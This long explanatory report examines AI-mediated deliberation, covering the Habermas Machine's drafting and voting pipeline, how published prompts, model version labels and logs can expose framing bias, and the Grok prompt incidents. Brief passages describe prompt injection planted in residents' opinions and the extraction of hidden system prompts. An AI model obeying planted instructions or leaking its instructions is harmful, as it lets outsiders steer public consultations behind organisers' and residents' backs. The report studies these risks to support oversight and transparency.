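# What published prompts, model versions and logs reveal about AI-assisted deliberation

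## How an AI mediator drafts a group statement, and what can be disclosed about it

Deliberation is the part of collective decision-making in which people give each other reasons before deciding. Its best-known organised form is the citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of residents discusses a policy question. Assemblies are expensive, limited in size, and do not always give every participant an equal hearing. In AI-assisted deliberation, participants write down their views, and a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) turns these into a summary, a list of options or a statement that the whole group could endorse. A system that does this is called an AI mediator.

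Whoever writes the summary has a good deal of influence over what the group ends up discussing. One proposed safeguard for AI mediators is for the organisers to publish the instructions they gave the model, the exact model, its settings and a full record of the texts it produced, so that other people can check the work. What they can detect from this material depends on how a group statement is produced, and one well-documented system shows that process in detail.

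### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe an AI mediator that they built at Google DeepMind and tested with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants dealt privately with the software and never addressed one another. Groups usually had five members and worked through three questions in about an hour.

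For one question the procedure runs like this:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A generative model (a 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022) takes in the opinions and produces 16 candidate statements. Each candidate is a draft, whether or not anyone ever sees it.
3. A smaller reward model estimates how much each participant would agree with each draft, given what that person wrote. The scores yield a predicted ranking of the 16 drafts for every member of the group.
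4. The software combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule, the Schulze method, and keeps the winner. It repeats the whole exercise several times, so that participants have several winners to compare.
5. Participants rate and rank the statements on their screens. The same voting rule, applied to these real rankings, picks one.
6. Each participant writes a critique of that statement. The generative model receives the critiques along with the original opinions and the winning statement, and a second cycle of drafting, selection and voting follows.
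7. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method compares drafts in pairs. Let d(A,B) be the number of people who rank draft A above draft B. A draft that beats every other draft head to head wins. If majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the smallest d along it, and A wins if its strongest chain to every other draft is at least as strong as the strongest chain back. DeepMind's team wanted a rule with independence of clones, which means that near-copies of a draft do not split its vote. This property is useful here because language models produce many near-copies.

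The system therefore holds two elections, a simulated one in step 4 and a later one in which participants vote. In the simulated election, the ballots are a reward model's predictions. The model learned to make them from earlier participants' rankings, which the team broke down into pairs. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two drafts for one person, the predicted probability that this person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))). The model outputs a score for each draft but no reasons. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that groups endorsed. For each statement that participants see, this election has also ruled out 15 others that they never read.

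### What the trials found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the human mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest margin over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but its advantage in endorsement remained when the analysis controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters judged its statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference between machine and human on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

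Between 64% and 68% of final choices went to the revised statement. A further experiment, in which some revisions ignored the critiques, suggested that this preference came from the critiques and not just from seeing a later text. Groups also ended less divided, as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points. Groups who only read each other's opinions showed no such change.

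The team then tested whether the machine had favoured anyone. They converted every opinion and statement into a vector of numbers and placed it on a scale from "disagree" to "agree" on each question. Those in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, opinions shifted in the same direction across the groups on five of nine questions. For example, agreement that Britain should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no significant link between such shifts and any lean towards one side in the machine's statements.

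This is useful evidence, but a text's position on the line shows only which side of a question it is on. Two statements can sit at much the same point even if they favour a policy for quite different reasons and attach quite different conditions to it.

### A congestion charge, framed two ways

A text's framing is the aspect of an issue that it makes central. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines from the organisation AlgorithmWatch, Helming and Marsh give an example about city traffic. A chatbot asked for the best way to reduce congestion might recommend congestion pricing as the most efficient solution, or more public transport because it serves all income levels. Both answers are defensible on the facts, but they lead to different policies.

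Suppose a town consults its residents on a peak-hour charge for driving into the centre. Some residents write about queues and late buses. Others write about cleaners and care workers who drive in before the first bus and could not afford the charge. From these submissions, an AI mediator could produce an efficiency draft, which supports the charge because it would cut peak traffic and mentions low-income commuters near the end. It could also produce a fairness draft, which accepts the charge if low-income commuters get a discount and earlier buses. Neither draft misreports anyone, but the council would probably spend its meeting on the price if it received the first draft and on exemptions if it received the second.

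The American political scientist William Riker called winning in this way "heresthetics". Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001), in *William Harrison Riker*, credit him with coining the term in 1984 for the manipulation of the structure of issues for political advantage. Rhetoric tries to change what people want, while heresthetics changes only the options or the dimension along which people compare them. *An Intellectual Odyssey*, on Riker's thought, quotes his picture of a "misty swamp" of possible subjects from which politicians form the set that a group considers. *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (2018), in Policy & Politics, describes a real case in which politicians stopped presenting a change to education funding as a budget emergency and began presenting it as a matter of fairness.

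A mediator can have the same effect without political aims. Suppose that, without instructions on framing, the model presents the charge as a matter of fairness in one draft out of 20. If the drafts are independent, the chance that a batch of 16 contains at least one fairness draft is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. The chance is 19% with four drafts and 81% with 32, a number that Tessler and colleagues mention in their 2026 paper. Independence of clones helps a lone fairness draft by preventing the 15 efficiency drafts from gaining an advantage through their numbers, but it can't help a framing that appears in none of the drafts.

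### Choices that participants do not see

People in the Habermas Machine trials knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Having an algorithm write them involved many decisions, and the same ones would arise in the town.

The process starts with a question. DeepMind's researchers wrote 175 sample questions, had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more, and vetted these for safety, clarity and the likelihood of varied discussion, which left about 5,500. A town has only one question to write, but the wording affects the answers. "How should we reduce traffic?" leaves obvious room to suggest buses, which "Should we introduce a congestion charge?" does not.

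A mediator's instructions also shape its statements. The Habermas Machine owed much of its behaviour to training on the task. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that such a mediator could also be built from an ordinary chatbot, and in that case far more depends on the prompt. The prompt usually consists of a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any participant's text, and a prompt template, whose blanks the software fills in at run time. Small technical limits matter too. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a mediator for simulated lawmakers that receives their positions in random order and may use at most 200 tokens per statement. A token is a word or part of one, so the limit is roughly 150 English words, which leaves little room for a second framing.

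The choice of model also affects the group statement, so replacing the model is a substantive change. The Habermas Machine's generative model was trained on statements that people in 578 earlier groups had rated highly, so the statements it wrote for later groups reflected those people's preferences. Tessler and colleagues compared their tuned system with a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, and found evidence that their own did better.

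An organiser can also disclose the number of drafts and any filter that discards some of them before the ranking. The Habermas Machine removed exact duplicates but had no special mechanism to make the remaining drafts diverse. Another organiser might screen out drafts that are too long, too blunt or off topic, and the off-topic filter could easily discard a draft about bus timetables.

The ranking depends on a view of fairness. In an earlier system, DeepMind tried several ways of combining predicted approval, from a utilitarian rule that counts everyone equally to a Rawlsian rule that counts only the most dissatisfied person. If the least satisfied residents are the low-income commuters, a Rawlsian rule will tend to pick the fairness draft, while a utilitarian rule may well pick a different one.

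Human edits come last. The published protocol for the Habermas Machine has no editing step, but a council's communications office would very likely want one. Moving a sentence about low-income commuters from the top of a statement to the bottom changes the framing without changing any facts.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) collects several scholarly criticisms of AI-mediated deliberation, including that optimisation targets, training data and aggregation methods all build in some idea of what deliberation is for, and that participants cannot tell whose views shaped which phrase. Publication is relevant to both criticisms, but more directly to the first, because readers can see an aggregation rule in a published document. Tracing a phrase back to a resident takes further work, even when every submission is available.

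### What organisers could publish

| Item | What it contains | What it could show in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Final wording, earlier wordings, who approved them | Whether alternatives to a charge were open for discussion |
| System prompt and prompt template | Standing instructions, and the text with blanks that surrounds residents' opinions | Any line that asks for one framing |
| Model version | The specific trained model, as distinct from a product name that may point to different models over time | Which model wrote the drafts, and whether it changed midway |
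| Sampling settings and seed | Temperature, cutoffs and similar parameters that govern the pick of each next token; the number that fixes the random draws | The conditions for running the request again |
| Inputs | Opinions and critiques, in the form and order in which the model received them | Whether the submissions about early shifts reached the model |
| Drafts | Every candidate text, including those nobody saw | How many drafts used each framing |
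| Selection | Filters, reward-model scores, predicted rankings, voting rule | Where the fairness drafts dropped out |
| Votes | Residents' own ratings and rankings | Whether the forecasts matched real preferences |
| Human edits | Text before and after, with author and time | Who moved the sentence about low-income commuters |
| Reasoning trace | Text that some models write while working towards an answer, in full or in summary | What the model wrote about framing before it drafted |

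A deliberation log is the record of inputs, prompts, settings, drafts, rankings, votes and edits from one deliberation. Some newer designs need a longer log because the opinions going into the mediator are themselves model output, with their own prompts and settings to disclose. *Habermolt* (2026), for example, objects that people still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, and uses AI representatives to deliberate on their behalf.

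### Who would use the record

Participants know better than anyone else what they meant. A resident who wrote about the first bus can check whether the statement mentions it and, if not, look for it in the drafts. But participants have little time, and most will not read a prompt template. They benefit from a short, plain account of how the statement was drafted, the drafts themselves and a way to object. Zaghouani proposes letting participants flag any clause that misrepresents them, and ask what their contribution influenced and why a given clause appears.

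The organisers, including the council and any contractor running the software, can keep the entire log without publishing it. They need it to check a supplier's work and their own. Helming and Marsh recommend that anyone who uses a chatbot for policy work keep a short record of what it contributed, what they accepted and which other framings they considered, and that a second, designated person check that record. This advice also suits a consultation. Its weakness is that the organisers, who may have slanted the process themselves, decide what goes into the record.

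Outside reviewers include researchers, journalists, auditors and campaigners against the charge. They have the skills or the motive to run tests, but can work only with what the organisers release. The natural standard for them comes from *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), which takes transparency in democratic decisions to mean that people can easily replicate the process, or the computation, behind an outcome. Replicating a language model's output is harder than recounting paper ballots, which anyone can do. The paper also describes a lasting tension between language models and democratic legitimacy.

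Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, go further and would keep language models well away from formal decision-making, because they see parts of that process as valuable in themselves and unfit for automation. Even full disclosure of how the software wrote the residents' statement does not really answer this objection, because the residents would still not have written it themselves.

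### Three faults a reviewer might look for

The most obvious fault is an instruction to favour one side. In the town, this could be a line in the system prompt telling the model to stress economic benefits. An instruction can also favour a side without mentioning the issue. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied the "Explain this post" button on the social network X, which uses the model Grok and has a public prompt template. On posts about abortion, Grok's explanations backed pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced the difference to a general guideline that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, neither of their two measures of bias was statistically significant.

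Even when nothing is wrong with the prompt, the process can depart from the announced procedure. For example, a council might say it will generate 16 drafts, then generate 16 on five separate occasions and keep the batch it likes. Or a supplier might change the model halfway through the consultation. Some departures are innocent, such as a second run after a crash, and some favour nobody. To find a departure, a reviewer needs both an announcement made before the event and a record of the event. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues registered their sample sizes, exclusion rules and main analyses in advance, and a council could do the same with its prompt, model version and number of drafts.

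Unintended bias can remain even when the instructions are neutral and everyone follows the procedure. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine language models social media posts to improve, or arguments to turn into posts, and explicitly told them to preserve the author's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions. When improving existing posts, Google's Gemma 3 moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". A mediator in the town could have a similar bias towards efficiency, and neither the prompt nor the log would record it as a decision. To detect it, a reviewer would have to generate many drafts and count how many leaned that way.

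## Published prompts: what they show and which instructions they leave out

Organisers write a mediator's prompt in ordinary language, so a resident with no technical training can read it and object to a line. It is the easiest part of the record to inspect. A published prompt is good evidence of what the organisers asked the model to do, but much weaker evidence of what the model did. It may also be only part of the text the model received.

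### Two prompts for the congestion charge

Two invented prompts for the town's consultation show how much a reader can find. This one is openly slanted:

> You are writing for a council that plans to introduce a peak-hour charge for driving into the town centre. Summarise residents' opinions in one statement. Begin with the benefits for traffic and the local economy. Describe objections as concerns that the council can address. Do not suggest that the charge might not go ahead.

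Anyone who reads the published prompt can see that the council has fixed the order of the arguments, reduced objections to details and ruled out one of the answers to its own question. A resident can complain about this using the prompt alone.

The slant is harder to see here:

> You are an impartial facilitator. Summarise the residents' opinions on the proposed charge in one clear statement of up to 120 words that as many of them as possible can support. Cover congestion, air quality, bus reliability and the effect on shops. Build on common ground, and leave out points that only a few people raise. Treat all participants with respect.

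This prompt leaves little room for the fairness framing, although a council could defend every sentence of it at a public meeting. None of the listed themes covers who can afford the charge. If a resident wrote about care workers who drive in before the first bus, the point could only go under "bus reliability", where it would become a remark about punctuality. The instruction to leave out rarely raised points also works against early-shift workers, because they are probably a minority of those who reply. Looking for the widest support tends to remove conditions, so that "yes, if there is a discount" becomes "yes". A summary of 120 words on four themes has about 30 words for each.

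To find this kind of narrowing, a reader has to compare the prompt with the submissions. One method is to check, for each instruction, which submissions could not appear in a statement that followed it. If the main points of 12 out of 40 residents fall outside the four themes, the list excludes the main points of 30% of residents before the model generates any text.

The instruction to build on common ground needs particular care, because a model's statement may omit dissent even if nobody told the model to. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of 10 questions, had several models summarise them, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority stances. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns against "premature consensus" for similar reasons.

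In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts on a larger scale. They collected leaked or published system prompts from 88 commercial AI products, split them into single instructions and labelled these as protective of users or problematic on eight dimensions, including truthfulness, manipulation and neutrality. A language model proposed labels, six trained annotators screened them, and a problematic label stood only if three experts all agreed. This produced 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. At least one problematic instruction appeared in 34 of the 88 products, nearly always in the same prompt as protective ones, so an instruction to be neutral doesn't show that the rest of a prompt is free of problems.

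The neutral-sounding prompt would probably pass under this method. Lin and colleagues exclude what they call core logic, meaning instructions the product needs to do its job, because they regard these as design decisions rather than ethical ones. In a mediator, the instruction to write a statement that most people can support is core logic, and the list of themes arguably is too. An audit of deliberation would have to start with these instructions.

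Reading a prompt, however carefully, does not establish its effect. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on system-level instructions and finds contradictory claims about how well they work. Some studies report that stating values explicitly makes unsafe outputs rarer. Others report that models lose track of instructions in long contexts, or follow a low-priority instruction more reliably than a high-priority one. The review warns of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a principle while the system behaves differently. This matters for policy because US federal procurement rules already accept a disclosed system prompt as evidence of neutrality. If the town's prompt contains the words "impartial facilitator", finding out what they do requires running the mediator again without them.

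### Whether the position of an instruction matters

A chat model receives a system prompt as well as the user's messages, and the system prompt is meant to take precedence. An organiser can often put the same information in either place. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this choice affects bias. The study used six commercial models, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 50 descriptions of demographic groups, such as "socialist", "Christian" or "union leader". Either the system prompt ("You are talking to...") or the user's message ("I am...") said that the user belonged to one of these groups. The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

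A separate classifier scored each description for negative sentiment. Let s(i,j) be the score when the model describes group j to a user from group i. The bias for group j is the highest score across all users minus the lowest:

B(j) = max s(i,j) − min s(i,j)

If the model describes centrists the same way to everyone, B is zero for centrists. The researchers averaged B over all the groups described, then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. A positive difference means more bias when the information is in the system prompt.

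| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

The gap was larger in the bigger model in every pair. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its system prompt that the user was a socialist, it described centrists as people who preserve economic inequality, but when the user said so in a message, it described them neutrally, as people who draw on both left and right.

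A second experiment used 40 scenarios in which each model ranked four cases for a scarce resource, such as an organ transplant. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than stating it in the user's message. When the prompt only hinted at the identity through tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings moved further if the hints were in the user's message.

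The two prompts differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user's message lacked, so some of the measured gap may come from that instruction. Developers have since replaced all six models, so the numbers do not apply to a mediator built today.

A useful disclosure labels each passage with the role in which the model received it. The town's council might write in the system prompt that most respondents commute by car, or it might leave residents to mention this themselves. If it publishes everything as one block of text, readers can't tell which it did.

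### Instructions outside the published file

The council's prompt may be only one of several sets of instructions the model receives. The company that provides the model can add its own, and so can a contractor that builds the mediator. Neumann and colleagues point out in *Position is Power* that each organisation in such a chain typically sees only what it added itself.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, came across one of these layers of hidden instructions in August 2025. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the API, the interface developers use to build their own products, and it answered correctly although he had not supplied the date. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had been added to the hidden instructions without replacing them. Another user extracted what seemed to be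 the hidden text, which included a default towards short answers. A default like that could lead the town's mediator to leave out a statement's second framing, and the council would not know.

A provider's published prompts may not cover a contractor's use of its models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that the prompts Anthropic publishes for its chat products do not apply to its API, which a contractor would normally use.

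A published prompt template also omits the text that software inserts into its blanks. If a template has a blank called "council guidance", the software might leave it empty on Monday and insert "give priority to economic effects" on Thursday, without any change to the published file.

Background documents can steer a statement even if they contain no instructions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that a mediator could draw on a vetted set of balanced information or search the web. If the town's mediator receives the council's traffic forecast but no survey of shift workers, it has better material for the efficiency draft. Some products also have a memory that carries information between conversations, so information from a week of staff testing could carry into the real consultation. Software can also insert instructions late. Willison noted in April 2026 that OpenAI's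 coding agent Codex, for example, adds text from prompt files at the end of a turn.

The best remedy is for organisers to publish both the template and the complete text their software sent for each draft, in order and with the blanks filled. The complete text includes inserted guidance, retrieved documents and any memory their software adds, but not text that the provider adds afterwards. A council that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids that problem because it assembles the whole input itself.

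Asking a model to recite its instructions is an unreliable substitute for a published prompt. Some prompts include an instruction to refuse such requests. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (July 2025), Willison discussed a screenshot of the model producing what looked like its prompt, but he could not rule out that it had found a different version's prompt by searching the web.

### The Grok prompts

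On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to answer unrelated questions on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, somebody had bypassed the company's review process at about 3:15 that morning and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised stricter checks and a 24-hour monitoring team.

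A public template allowed Tsirtsis and colleagues to trace Grok's lean on abortion to one guideline. But published prompts don't show every change that affects a model's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that in tests that April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that the company might have adjusted the model itself, which no published prompt would show.

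The next failure came in July. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that, over the 4 July holiday weekend, xAI added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI deleted the instruction on 9 July. The next day, Willison said his best guess was that this instruction and a neighbouring line about media bias had caused the posts.

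On 12 July the @grok account blamed three other instructions, including one that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering (reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update that was live for 16 hours had accidentally brought in outdated instructions. Willison checked the history of the published prompts and did not find the line about offending people.

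Outside readers could therefore see a public prompt file, an instruction in it that was plausibly to blame, and the date it was deleted, but if xAI's account is right, the cause was in other text. They could not check that account either, since xAI said it had identified the lines responsible through experiments on its own system, using instructions that nobody outside had seen. Willison blamed the company's practice of updating the public files by hand, and recommended updating them automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

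Most of xAI's prompt files are in Jinja, a template language that combines fixed text with variables and conditions. A public Jinja file can be an exact copy of the template in use while the software fills a variable with an old paragraph stored elsewhere. If the missing text was inserted this way, automatic updates to the public files would not have revealed it. There is no public evidence that the July instructions got in like this, but someone reading only the template could not have noticed if they had.

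In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still described xAI as regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompt files, although the company had updated other projects that September. A visitor cannot tell whether the prompts had stayed the same for almost 10 months or the company had stopped posting the changes. By spring 2026 Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products.

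### What readers want, and prompt cards

Full prompts can be so long that few residents would read one before a consultation about traffic. The average length of those that Lin and colleagues studied grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 (roughly 5,000 English words) in late 2025.

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, sorted the contents of 1,309 real system prompts into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its communication style and its values. They then showed examples to 109 people and asked what they would want to see. Of these participants, 68% definitely wanted some transparency and another 21% said it depended on the situation, often on how sensitive the task was. Their most common reasons were trust and a wish to know what the system can and cannot do. But 73% of participants accepted security risks as a valid argument against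 publication, and 57% accepted the potential for misuse.

Only 27% of participants preferred the complete prompt and 23% preferred a summary, with the rest spread over explanations, selected topics and other formats. People more often chose a summary for the start of a new chat and the full text for a settings page. The sample was small, most participants used AI at least weekly, and the questions were about chatbots in general, so the percentages are at best a rough guide for a town consultation. Still, they suggest that a sensible arrangement would be a short explanation on the page where residents write their opinions, with a link to everything else.

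A prompt card could serve as that explanation. *What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea from model cards, the short documents that many developers publish with a trained model. A prompt card names the exact model and covers the intended use, input data, context, prompt structure, any analysis results, data security, ethical issues and known limitations. The context section is the most useful for a mediator because it covers the system prompt, worked examples and retrieved documents, including where these came from and how often they change.

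Caut and colleagues wrote cards for three applications that turn numbers into text. The card for a football-scouting tool rules out professional use, partly because the data is old. The card for a personality test quotes the role given to the model, a recruiter, and explains how the software converts scores into adjectives. Caut and colleagues acknowledge that such conversions involve judgement. For example, a footballer who is "below average" in the Premier League is not below average among people in general.

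In the town's card, the council would have to give a reason for the four themes, which may well lead someone to notice that affordability is missing. The card should also report the results of tests that the council ran before the consultation, such as how many of 50 trial drafts mentioned low-income commuters. The format has room for such results, but it sets no pass mark and requires no outside check, so a council could fill in every section after very little testing.

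### Arguments for keeping prompts secret

Companies that keep their prompts confidential usually cite security and trade secrets. Someone who knows the exact instructions can more easily write text that overrides them, an attack known as prompt injection. A competitor could also quickly copy a prompt that a supplier may have spent months developing.

In deliberation, participants may also write for the software instead of for each other. If residents know that the mediator leaves out points that only a few people raise, one of them can ask 30 neighbours to submit the same sentence. Another might plant text in an opinion, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* studies this vulnerability in AI-written consensus statements, using opinions on 301 policy questions from a British experiment. The researchers behind that experiment had arranged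 the opinions on each question in about 20 random orders, producing 6,020 prompts.

The trade-secrets argument is the weakest of these in a public consultation, because the council is the customer and can make publication a condition of the contract. The participants in *Who Controls the Conversation?* also had little sympathy for it. Brand protection and legal liability worried them least of the arguments against transparency that Neumann and colleagues offered them.

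One reply to the security concern is that secrecy does not work. *Just Ask* (2026) extracted system prompts from deployed models and concluded that keeping them secret "is not achievable with current technology". If so, a well-organised campaign could get the town's prompt while ordinary residents could not, which is worse than everyone having it. But this reply is weaker for a mediator than for a chatbot. The researchers could query the models repeatedly, whereas a resident who submits one 200-word opinion and later sees one statement has far fewer chances to extract the prompt.

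The instructions that matter most for framing, such as the list of themes, the word limit and the instruction to seek common ground, rarely have anything to do with security. The council could publish all of these and withhold only the lines that help the model recognise planted instructions. Residents could still tailor their opinions to the themes, but people also do that in consultations run by human officials, and the council can look for identical submissions.

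Delayed publication deals with tailoring more directly. The council fixes the prompt in advance, in a way it can later prove, keeps it private while residents are writing, and releases it before councillors vote. In a process with a critique stage, like the Habermas Machine's, the council would have to wait until the critiques were in. The drawback is that nobody can object to a theme missing from the prompt until the drafts have been written without it.

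The other compromise is confidential review. Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before launch. Prompts that meet a common standard would receive a public certificate, and the rest would go back with a report on what to fix. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly provides for evaluators to see the system prompt. Confidential review suits the defensive lines, but for the rest of the prompt, residents would have to trust a reviewer they probably did not choose. A certificate also applies only to the version the reviewer read, and developers can change prompts often. In July 2025, xAI edited Grok's public prompts on three days in one week.

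## Model versions: checking that the named model produced the text

A reviewer who wants to test the town's prompt needs to know exactly which model the council used, and a product name such as "Claude" or "ChatGPT" is not specific enough. Publishing a precise version label is easy, but getting evidence that the labelled model wrote the drafts is much harder, especially if the developer keeps the model's parameters private.

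### What a version label should contain

Software requests a model by an identifier. Anthropic's identifier claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, for example, ends in the date of a fixed snapshot, while the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic stated that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change, whereas an alias moves to the newest snapshot. If the town's contractor used an alias and a new snapshot came out halfway through the consultation, the later drafts would come from a different model even if the contractor's code stayed the same. Newer identifiers are harder to interpret because, from the 4.6 generation of Claude onwards, they can refer to a fixed snapshot without including a date, according to *Claude API model guide gets a new top tier*. A label should therefore state whether the identifier is fixed and when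 the contractor used it.

The label should also state the model's numerical precision. A model's parameters are numbers, and a provider can save memory by storing each one in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes the probabilities from which the software picks each token. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looked at 37 services offering one of two open-weight models and found that 10 stated no precision.

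The label should also name the company that ran the model, because several companies may offer the same open-weight model and run it differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites evaluations of companies serving the model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version on rough measures of how the model used external tools. If the contractor buys access through a gateway, a service that resells other companies' models, the label should name both the gateway and the company that ran the model.

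For an open-weight model, the council can add a fingerprint of the weight file, which contains the model's parameters. The fingerprint is a short string that a standard program calculates from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. A reviewer who downloads the weights can repeat the calculation. A match confirms that the reviewer has the file the council named, but not that this file produced the drafts.

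Finally, the label should list the settings that the contractor was free to vary, because a label that gives only the model's name invites false accusations of substitution. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried six methods for detecting a substituted model on honest services that ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine ordinary configurations. Three of the methods wrongly flagged every service that had switched off the model's reasoning mode. Using their own evidence, the researchers wrongly accused 68.6% of honest services when they compared them with the default configuration alone, but only 1.4% when they allowed for all nine configurations. Collecting more data made false accusations more frequent when the comparison was with the default alone, because the differences were real but came from the settings, not from a substituted model.

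### Changes under an unchanged name

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. On a test of whether numbers were prime, performance differed by up to 60% between versions. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses this early example of drift to illustrate what it calls the versioning problem: a model's past outputs are a guide to its future behaviour only if its name still refers to the same system.

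Recording a dated snapshot deals with silent updates, but not with faults in the system that runs the model. In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. InfoQ (2025) summarised Anthropic's explanation. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second was a faulty server configuration that corrupted outputs from three models over several days. The third was a compiler error in the step that finds the most likely next tokens. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the routing bug affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August, and that it affected more after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic.

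Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in reply. Such characters would be obvious in a draft about a congestion charge, but a slightly worse summary would be easy to miss. Willison pointed out that Anthropic had previously said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Yet Claude Opus 4.1 degraded for 56.5 hours with the same name and weights, so users could not have detected the problem from the version label.

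Suppose the council had sent Sonnet 4 a total of 16 separate requests for drafts during that hour on 31 August. On average, two or three would have gone to the wrong servers, and the log would have shown the same correct identifier for all 16. A reviewer could connect the drafts to the fault only if the log recorded the time of each request and Anthropic published the dates of the fault.

Products built on a model can also change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes to the company's coding tool, all made while the model names stayed the same. In March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model works before answering, from high to medium. Later that month it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning. In April it added a system prompt instruction that limited most final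 answers to 100 words, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance. The API was not affected, so the changes would have reached a contractor only through the finished product. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems its users reported, which suggests that a reviewer with a handful of drafts would have had little chance of detecting them.

According to InfoQ (2026), users also complained that the tool handed some tasks to a smaller model, Haiku, a switch they could see only in detailed logs. If a mediator works this way, a single model label for the whole consultation would be wrong, so the council needs to record a model identifier for every draft.

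### Judging from the text alone

A contractor could also name one model and use another, perhaps to save money or because the named model was busy. A reviewer who sees only the text then has to decide whether the named model wrote it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat this as a statistical test. They assume the provider is honest and look for outputs that do not fit that assumption. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest provider, and its power is the probability that it detects a substitution.

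Cai and colleagues compared several tests, mainly on whether they could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself:

| Test | What the reviewer compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Writing style | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing |
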